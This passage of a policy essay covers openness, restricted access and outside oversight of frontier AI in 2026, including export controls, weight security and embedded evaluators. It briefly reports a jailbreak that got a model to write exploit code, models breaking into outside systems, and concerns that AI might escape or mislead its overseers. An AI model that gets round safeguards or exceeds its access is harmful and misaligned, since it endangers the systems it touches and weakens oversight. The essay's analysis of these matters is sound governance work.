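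Weston and Foerster accept "managed openness", under which researchers publish by default but hold back results when necessary to prevent harm. Bostrom would hold back the science near the end of development, whereas they want it open unless there is a particular reason to close it. They have a good point that people can't steer research they can't read. But they don't say who should manage openness or how much harm would justify secrecy, and leave both questions to continuing discussion as capabilities grow. Until those questions are answered, each laboratory decides for itself what to publish, which is roughly what happens already.

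### When a safety finding also improves capability

Almost everyone in this debate favours sharing safety research. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) asks frontier laboratories to share it, along with what they learn about new risks. Bostrom approved of sharing it provided that this did not reveal too much else, which is hard to ensure because some of the most useful safety work also makes models better.

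Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI to do what people want, but it also made language models far more useful. Weston and Foerster list it among the advances that led to notable shifts in the field. They also expect greater capability to solve some safety problems. They suggest that users can trick models into breaking their rules partly because the models don't recognise the trick. If so, a developer would find it hard to publish the fix without also publishing a capability improvement.

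Developers would do better to decide case by case whether to publish safety findings that might also improve a model. If they withheld all such findings, they would withhold many of the best ones, and careless competitors would go without protections they might have adopted. For each finding, developers can ask what a rival would gain that it could not soon discover for itself, and how much damage would follow if it lacked the protection. A method for detecting when a model lies should probably be public even if it also helps engineers find bugs. The case for publishing is weaker for a training technique that makes models slightly safer and much more capable, and the developer might share it only with other laboratories that have agreed to precautions.

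### OpenAI's figures and the cost of revealing capability

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The figures cover models from GPT-3.5 to one that OpenAI had not released. Pachocki acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Competitors can use the figures to judge OpenAI's progress but not to learn its methods, so publishing them was close to a pure case of openness about capability.

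According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft soon reported a score for its own model on the same test, using OpenAI's test data with permission. The score placed its model at about the level of the one underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, so Microsoft could see that OpenAI's newest models were well ahead. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, and other outsiders asked whether a change in how the models split up text had distorted the comparison. Bostrom hoped for this kind of criticism, but the critics could not redo the calculation because OpenAI had measured its models on its own private code.

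Anthropic followed with its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". The exchange resembles the step-by-step openness that Askell and colleagues recommend, with each company revealing something after a rival had. It is modest evidence that disclosure can spread between competitors, but it doesn't show that disclosure makes them more careful, since publishing a number committed none of them to slow down.

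The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. It says the November model scores well above the company's best released model. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation that a company will have its strongest systems months before the public does. But the public now knows that these systems exist and roughly how strong they are, which is part of what he asked for.

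Some theory supports the worry about spurring rivals. Bostrom cites a simple model of an AI race in which transparency about capabilities raises the danger on average, even when it reveals nothing about how to build AI. For instance, a team that discovers it is just behind has a reason to drop safety work to catch up. Kokotajlo answers that everyone is already going as fast as possible. That may be true of the leading companies, but it is less plausible for a firm or government that has not yet decided to compete.

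A second disclosure from Anthropic is harder to judge. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, often far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the company needs. The statement contains no code, but it could encourage a smaller developer that had thought it couldn't afford to build frontier models. Lawmakers need the same fact, because a safety law that applied only above 10^26 operations would miss most of these models. It seems better that they know, but this case shows that information can help a competitor a good deal without being technical.

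### Safety as an excuse for secrecy

Companies have commercial reasons to keep secrets, and they may cite safety instead because it sounds better. Weston and Foerster repeat a warning from a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI that concern about misuse should not become an excuse for unnecessary secrecy. Partial openness is especially easy to abuse this way because it lets developers keep some things private and usually lets them decide which.

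AI companies sometimes openly give a commercial reason for withholding information. Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what outside evaluators may publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Trade secrets can matter for safety as well, since a stolen training method may help a reckless competitor. But a company that relies on this argument should be able to explain how someone could misuse the information. That is easy to explain for the weights of a model that could help make a pathogen, but much harder for a list of who can halt a training run.

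Rivals' disclosures offer another check. After OpenAI released its perplexity figures, the commentator Nathan Calvin argued that such figures could not be very commercially sensitive and that Anthropic should publish its own. thezvi thought American securities law might prevent this until 14 December, because Anthropic was in a quiet period after selling shares to the public. Anthropic published its figures on 4 December. The company had not cited the law as a reason for withholding them, but the episode suggests that disclosure can become easier once a competitor has gone first.

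Voluntary disclosure also has the weakness that Bostrom found in voluntary code sharing. A company can publish its scores while they are reassuring and stop when they become alarming. OpenAI has gone further than most in accepting this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in September 2026 the company said disclosing particular risks and safeguards was not enough, and that the public needed to understand how the most capable systems were developing inside laboratories. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It also wants to protect "proprietary information", so such a law would have to define what counts as proprietary or let companies decide.

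## The case for keeping the strongest systems in few hands

Supporters of restricted access argue that only trustworthy people should have AI systems that can do great harm. Like Alexander, they worry about the least careful person in the world, and they want to keep that person from getting such a system. On this view, development is controlled when someone knows who holds each dangerous system and can take it away, and beneficial when the holders use their position to protect everyone else.

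Companies and the US government acted on this view in 2026, but they disagreed about whom to trust. Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software, while for eighteen days the US Commerce Department used nationality as its criterion. Some people want to go much further and put all work on superintelligence into one national or international project.

### Withholding a model

The simplest restriction is not to release a model. This stops outsiders from misusing it unless they steal it, and the developer can still release it later, whereas published weights can't be taken back. But outsiders can't benefit from the model either. Rivals may also reach the same ability within months, so withholding a model mostly delays the spread of that ability.

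Keeping the strongest systems in few hands does not restrict how their developers use them. Outsiders could not see what Anthropic's staff were doing with the three unreleased models on its capability curve. Accidents can also happen without any outside user, as when OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face.

One reply is that government testers can examine these systems on the public's behalf. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated US officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. But it promised this access "before broad release", so the commitment may not cover a model the company plans to keep for itself.

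### Giving defenders a head start

A delay is worth more if somebody uses it to reduce the harm, which is the reason for releasing a model to vetted users first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker crash a machine or take it over. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

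Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to build models with similar abilities before long. It therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their job was to find and repair flaws in their own and open-source software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026).

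This approach suits cyber defence unusually well because people can benefit without access to the model. For example, anyone who installs a browser patched using Mythos is safer. The approach suits biology less well because a head start of a few months is not enough to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide.

The head start is also short. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber abilities, so defenders have roughly that long. That is enough time to fix a browser, but probably not water plant software that nobody has updated for ten years.

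A developer that picks the first users also influences which companies do well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also on access to models. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their competitors had reason to feel left out. On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. It declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not judge whether it had chosen well.

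### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only the vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitored requests to Fable 5. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model answered it instead.

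This arrangement restricts particular abilities and leaves the rest of the model open to everyone. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 never triggered the switch to a weaker model, so most people got nearly everything that the vetted partners had. Biologists got less, because the weaker model handled most questions in their field, including harmless ones.

The public version is only as safe as its classifiers. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its release and did not find one, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out jailbreaks entirely. It hopes to make them slow and costly enough that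 it can catch attackers before they succeed, and it keeps records of all traffic for 30 days to help.

### Checking who the user is

Giving some users more than others works only if the developer knows who they are. Anthropic already had an application scheme for security professionals, but it covered only the company's Opus and Sonnet models and offered a single level of access. In October 2026 the company added Mythos and divided the scheme into tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three:

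| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps review each case |

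Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give a business registration number. For the two higher tiers, organisations must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. An applicant for Red Team Access must provide evidence of security work, such as a testing accreditation. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes similar vetting for life scientists who want the newest model without its biology restrictions.

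These checks should stop anonymous criminals and people who open a new account each time the company bans them. They are less useful against insiders, because a passport doesn't reveal what someone intends, and an employee of an approved firm can take a bribe or lose a laptop. Anthropic also relies on applicants' word for some of the security measures. It mainly responds to these risks by limiting the number of users, monitoring what they do and making stolen credentials expire quickly. These measures can't identify a dishonest person in advance, but they reduce the damage that person can do.

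The checks are harder on small firms and individuals. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier, however skilled they are, even though they find many of the flaws that large firms miss. Anthropic does offer a separate route for small testing firms, which can send certificates and a redacted report of recent work.

### Guarding the weights

Vetting customers works only if the model's weights are secure, because a thief who copies them needs no account and can remove the safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal a model, including bribery, break-ins and attacks through suppliers. They also defined five levels of security, ranging from keeping out amateurs to resisting the most determined operations of the most capable states. They expected the highest level to require years of further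 work and help from national-security agencies.

Some of the protections are simple in principle. A developer can keep few copies of the weights, give few employees access to them and require two people to approve any transfer. It can also limit how fast data can leave the building. Because the weights of a large model take up so much space, stealing them would then take long enough for someone to notice. But researchers work with the weights every day, and each barrier slows them down. A company in a close race will be tempted to put off the most inconvenient protections.

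SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and kept using it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where the model was using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI. The members reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems.

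The intruders used the model but, as far as the reports show, did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But within a day, the most carefully restricted model of its time had reached people nobody had approved. The few hands it was meant to stay in included employees of contractors, cloud companies and dozens of partner organisations.

Supporters of weight security can reply that it does not have to be perfect. If only a handful of intelligence services can steal a model, far fewer people can misuse it than if anyone can download it, and delaying a theft gives defenders more time. This reply is persuasive when the threat comes from criminals or terrorists. It is weaker for superintelligence, because the states most able to steal the weights also have enough compute to use them.

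### Controlling exports of chips and models

Governments can restrict what companies sell to rivals. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China, on terms that have changed several times. Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects, very few factories can make the best ones, and frontier developers need huge numbers of them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that governments track AI chips as they track the material for nuclear weapons, by recording where each chip is and using features built into it to confirm its location.

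A shortage of chips slows a rival's training and limits how many copies of a model it can run. But the rival keeps the models it already has, and the shortage gives it a strong reason to make its own chips. Smugglers can also move chips through third countries, and foreign companies can rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a bill before Congress would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items, which suggests that existing law did not clearly allow it.

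Models are harder to control than chips because they can be sent across a border as files. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that extended export controls to model weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. A year later the Trump administration went further than the rule had by controlling who could send questions to a model.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

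On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

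Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration said Anthropic had failed to take the concern seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

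Anthropic replied that the report described routine defensive work. When it tested other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but if its tests were sound, the order took from the public an ability that people could easily get elsewhere, along with the rest of Fable 5.

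Some organisations, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview after the cut-off (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. It is hard to see how ENISA was a greater danger than a private company.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced similar pressure when Washington asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

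*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research with the government.

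The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Under American rules, showing a foreigner controlled technology or source code counts as an export, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the code or weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. The department might argue that access amounts to a transfer because a rival can use it for distillation. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

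The order was also much broader than the risk it cited. One of the regulations it relied on concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order also covered a Canadian accountant. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

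Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate jailbreaks on how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. An agreed scale might have kept Fable 5 running while officials decided, though it would not have settled whether foreigners should have access to Mythos 5.

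### Allies who lose access

European politicians had long known that they depended on American technology, but few had seen Washington switch some of it off. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Nolan (2026) collected these reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* and cited an estimate that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

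Cutting off allies harms security as well as diplomacy. Hospitals and banks in different countries run much of the same software, so a flaw left unrepaired in one country can help attackers in others. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that models like Mythos can help cyber defenders worldwide. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September, three months after the first partners.

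Supporters of the controls can answer that the government corrected the problem within weeks and that a better system would include allies from the start. Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister, made a similar request in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), saying that trusted partners should help shape the controls rather than have them imposed. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, so allies can't safely plan on having it.

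That gives allies a reason to build their own systems. After the shutdown, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The European Commission already planned to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford doubted that Europe should join a race and favoured smaller, more efficient models. If Lagodinsky's side prevails, a policy meant to keep the strongest systems in few hands will have led more countries to build them.

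### A single national project

Restrictions on users still leave several companies competing to build the next system. In the strongest form of this view, a single state-backed project would build it instead. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

The case for a government project starts with security. Unlike a private company, a government can run its own counter-intelligence service, vet employees as an intelligence agency does and retaliate against a foreign state. It could also combine the compute of several companies and end the race among them, although it would still have to choose to use the time gained to work on safety. A government project would also leave decisions that affect the whole country to officials whom voters can remove, at least in principle.

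*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which had earlier studied AI risk for the US State Department, examines what this would require. They interviewed data-centre builders, intelligence professionals and researchers at leading laboratories, and found the country badly prepared. An attack costing tens of thousands of dollars could put a data centre worth billions out of action for months. Many data-centre components come from China, which could tamper with them or delay replacements. The laboratories had put speed ahead of security.

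They argue mainly that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. If an American project built superintelligence in poorly secured buildings, a rival could take research that America had paid for. They therefore want security designed into data centres from the start, because adding it later is slow and expensive. They also want protection against the AI itself, which might try to escape or mislead the people running it, and checks to stop a few officials from using it for their own ends.

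Staffing is probably the hardest of these problems. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States are citizens of other countries, including China, and could not easily get a security clearance. A project that excluded them would be safer from spies but might fall behind or make more mistakes, including in its safety work. The June order created a smaller version of this problem when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's own models until the government exempted them two weeks later.

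Rivals would also take a national project as a sign that the country is trying to win. China's leaders might respond with a similar project and put more weight on speed. Supporters can reply, as Kokotajlo does, that rivals are already going as fast as they can. But it seems optimistic to expect a rival to ignore an open attempt at superintelligence when European governments, which are friendlier to the United States, reacted to an eighteen-day interruption by calling for their own AI.

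### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that if one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to stop the project while they could, rather than only compete with it. The rivals would expect to lose either way, because the state might dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone might suffer if it lost control.

If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, a rival could spy on the project and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, the rival could launch a cyberattack on the power supply or, in the extreme, bomb the data centre. The first state can foresee this, so it has reason not to try for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists. The paper recommends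 that states make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. It also recommends nonproliferation, meaning that the major powers would keep chips, model weights and dangerous abilities from terrorists and other hostile groups.

Deterrence between states would keep the strongest systems in few hands while preventing any one state from holding them alone. It needs no treaty, and even enemies would have a reason to take part. But it depends on each side knowing when the other has gone too far. Satellites can see missile silos, whereas progress towards superintelligence may come from a better algorithm running in a data centre that looks unchanged. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats a push to have AI take over AI research as an especially dangerous step. By the end of 2026, that was happening gradually at ordinary companies, with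 no single day on which a rival could say someone had crossed the line.

Sabotage is also less final than the nuclear comparison suggests. Destroying a data centre delays a project, but the researchers keep what they know, and copies of the weights may survive elsewhere. An attack on a nuclear power's territory could also start a war. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter, since few leaders would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project they expected a rival to wreck.

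The doctrine conflicts with Gladstone's advice, because cheap, quiet sabotage deters only while data centres remain vulnerable to it. If the United States made its data centres as secure as Jeremie and Edouard Harris recommend, a frightened rival would have to choose between accepting American dominance and using missiles, and it might decide to strike before the security work was finished. A government could reasonably want to keep out thieves and terrorists while leaving rivals some way to check on the project, but a facility that did both would be difficult to build.

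### A joint project and an inspecting agency

An international project might bring in rivals that a national one could provoke. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for the leading developers to coordinate and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast the most capable systems improve each year.

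They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a set level of capability or compute would come under an international authority that could inspect its systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely they were used and under what security. The authority could track computing and energy use to find undeclared projects. Companies and open-source developers working below the threshold would be exempt.

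In a joint project, member countries would have less reason to race one another and less to fear from the result, because they would all own it. But they would have to share their most valuable secrets with countries they spy on. Every member would have its own people inside the project, and a member that left could take what it had learned and start again alone. Someone would still have to decide how the finished system should be used.

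The events of June 2026 suggest that governments are far from sharing control of superintelligence. The United States would not let British hospitals or an EU security agency use a commercial product until it was satisfied about a minor jailbreak. Sharing control of superintelligence with China would take far more trust. An inspection agency would take less, because a state can admit inspectors without handing over its models. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of the agency's rules.

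## The case for outside oversight of developers

Supporters of outside oversight accept private companies building powerful AI as long as outsiders can inspect the work and, if necessary, stop it. On this view, development is controlled when no company alone decides whether its work is safe, and beneficial when elected governments set the limits. A country can start by overseeing the companies inside its own borders, so this approach requires less trust between states than a joint project would.

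Some developers say they agree. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) argues that no single laboratory should decide how fast AI advances and that the choice belongs to democratic processes.

Oversight tools give outsiders very different amounts of power. Disclosure lets them read what a company publishes. Testing lets them try the model, and an audit lets them check whether the company keeps its own rules. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and see much of what its staff see. Only a regulator that can block a release or a training run can overrule the company's managers, and in December 2026 the United States had no regulator with that job. When officials wanted to cut off access to Fable 5 that June, they used export law.

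### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A company that releases such a model must publish a report on it. The company must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. Companies with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

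The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can order the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

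California's higher threshold probably excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026, based on McCandlish's statement about training compute. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law uses the European threshold.

Disclosure also depends on the company's honesty about itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. He worries that companies will write one document to satisfy the law and run themselves by another. Khan (2026) similarly argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's blueprint, that if a developer both writes the report and decides what to redact as a trade secret, readers can't tell whether anything important is missing. Khan proposes that companies file the full version with a regulator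 and that someone rule on disputed redactions.

Incident reports pose their own problem because someone must define what counts as an incident. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, but Khan notes that four years later officials still had not settled which attacks companies must report.

### Testing, audit and the White House Accord

In the United States, government testing before release is voluntary. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets companies submit a model up to 30 days before its public release. Officials reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers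 would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a model without taking part in the testing.

Auditing became an industry-wide promise on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several companies' models had broken into outside systems that summer. The accord is one page long and, as Business Standard sets out, has four layers:

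1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that they don't break into technical systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

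Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies train their own large models.

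The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord leaves open whether Congress or an agency might later turn it into law, and it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can pick its own. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

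Outsiders appear only in the third layer, and they report to the company's own directors. The board committee is probably the strongest check in the accord because directors can overrule managers, but directors normally answer to shareholders. If a board ignored its auditor, the accord would give no one outside the company the right to step in.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits for a week mostly sees what the company has prepared, while embedded evaluators stay long enough to see ordinary work too. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

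METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to that description. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't make all its safety information public because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have desks, company computers and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

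Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also withholds the design of its models because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that, for similar reasons, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the evaluation team's work.

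METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

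| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with access much like that of Anthropic's risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models and records; employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |
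| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; selected models, tests and results | Findings, but no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
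| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own analysis software | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These projects are useful. For instance, Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). But thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

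Critics also say the assessors have far less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

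Some of the restrictions have a reasonable purpose. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, which should keep rumours out of the reports. But an employee's warning is most valuable when managers deny it, and in that case Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may also withhold material because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it agreed not to withhold data merely because the data look bad.

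Another restriction is on when assessors can publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what they find first. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that attackers could use. It makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since the public gains nothing from hearing about that later.

No evaluator at either company can stop a training run or a release. METR's only power is to publish, and it has already used its position to publish an estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work.

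### A regulator on the aviation model

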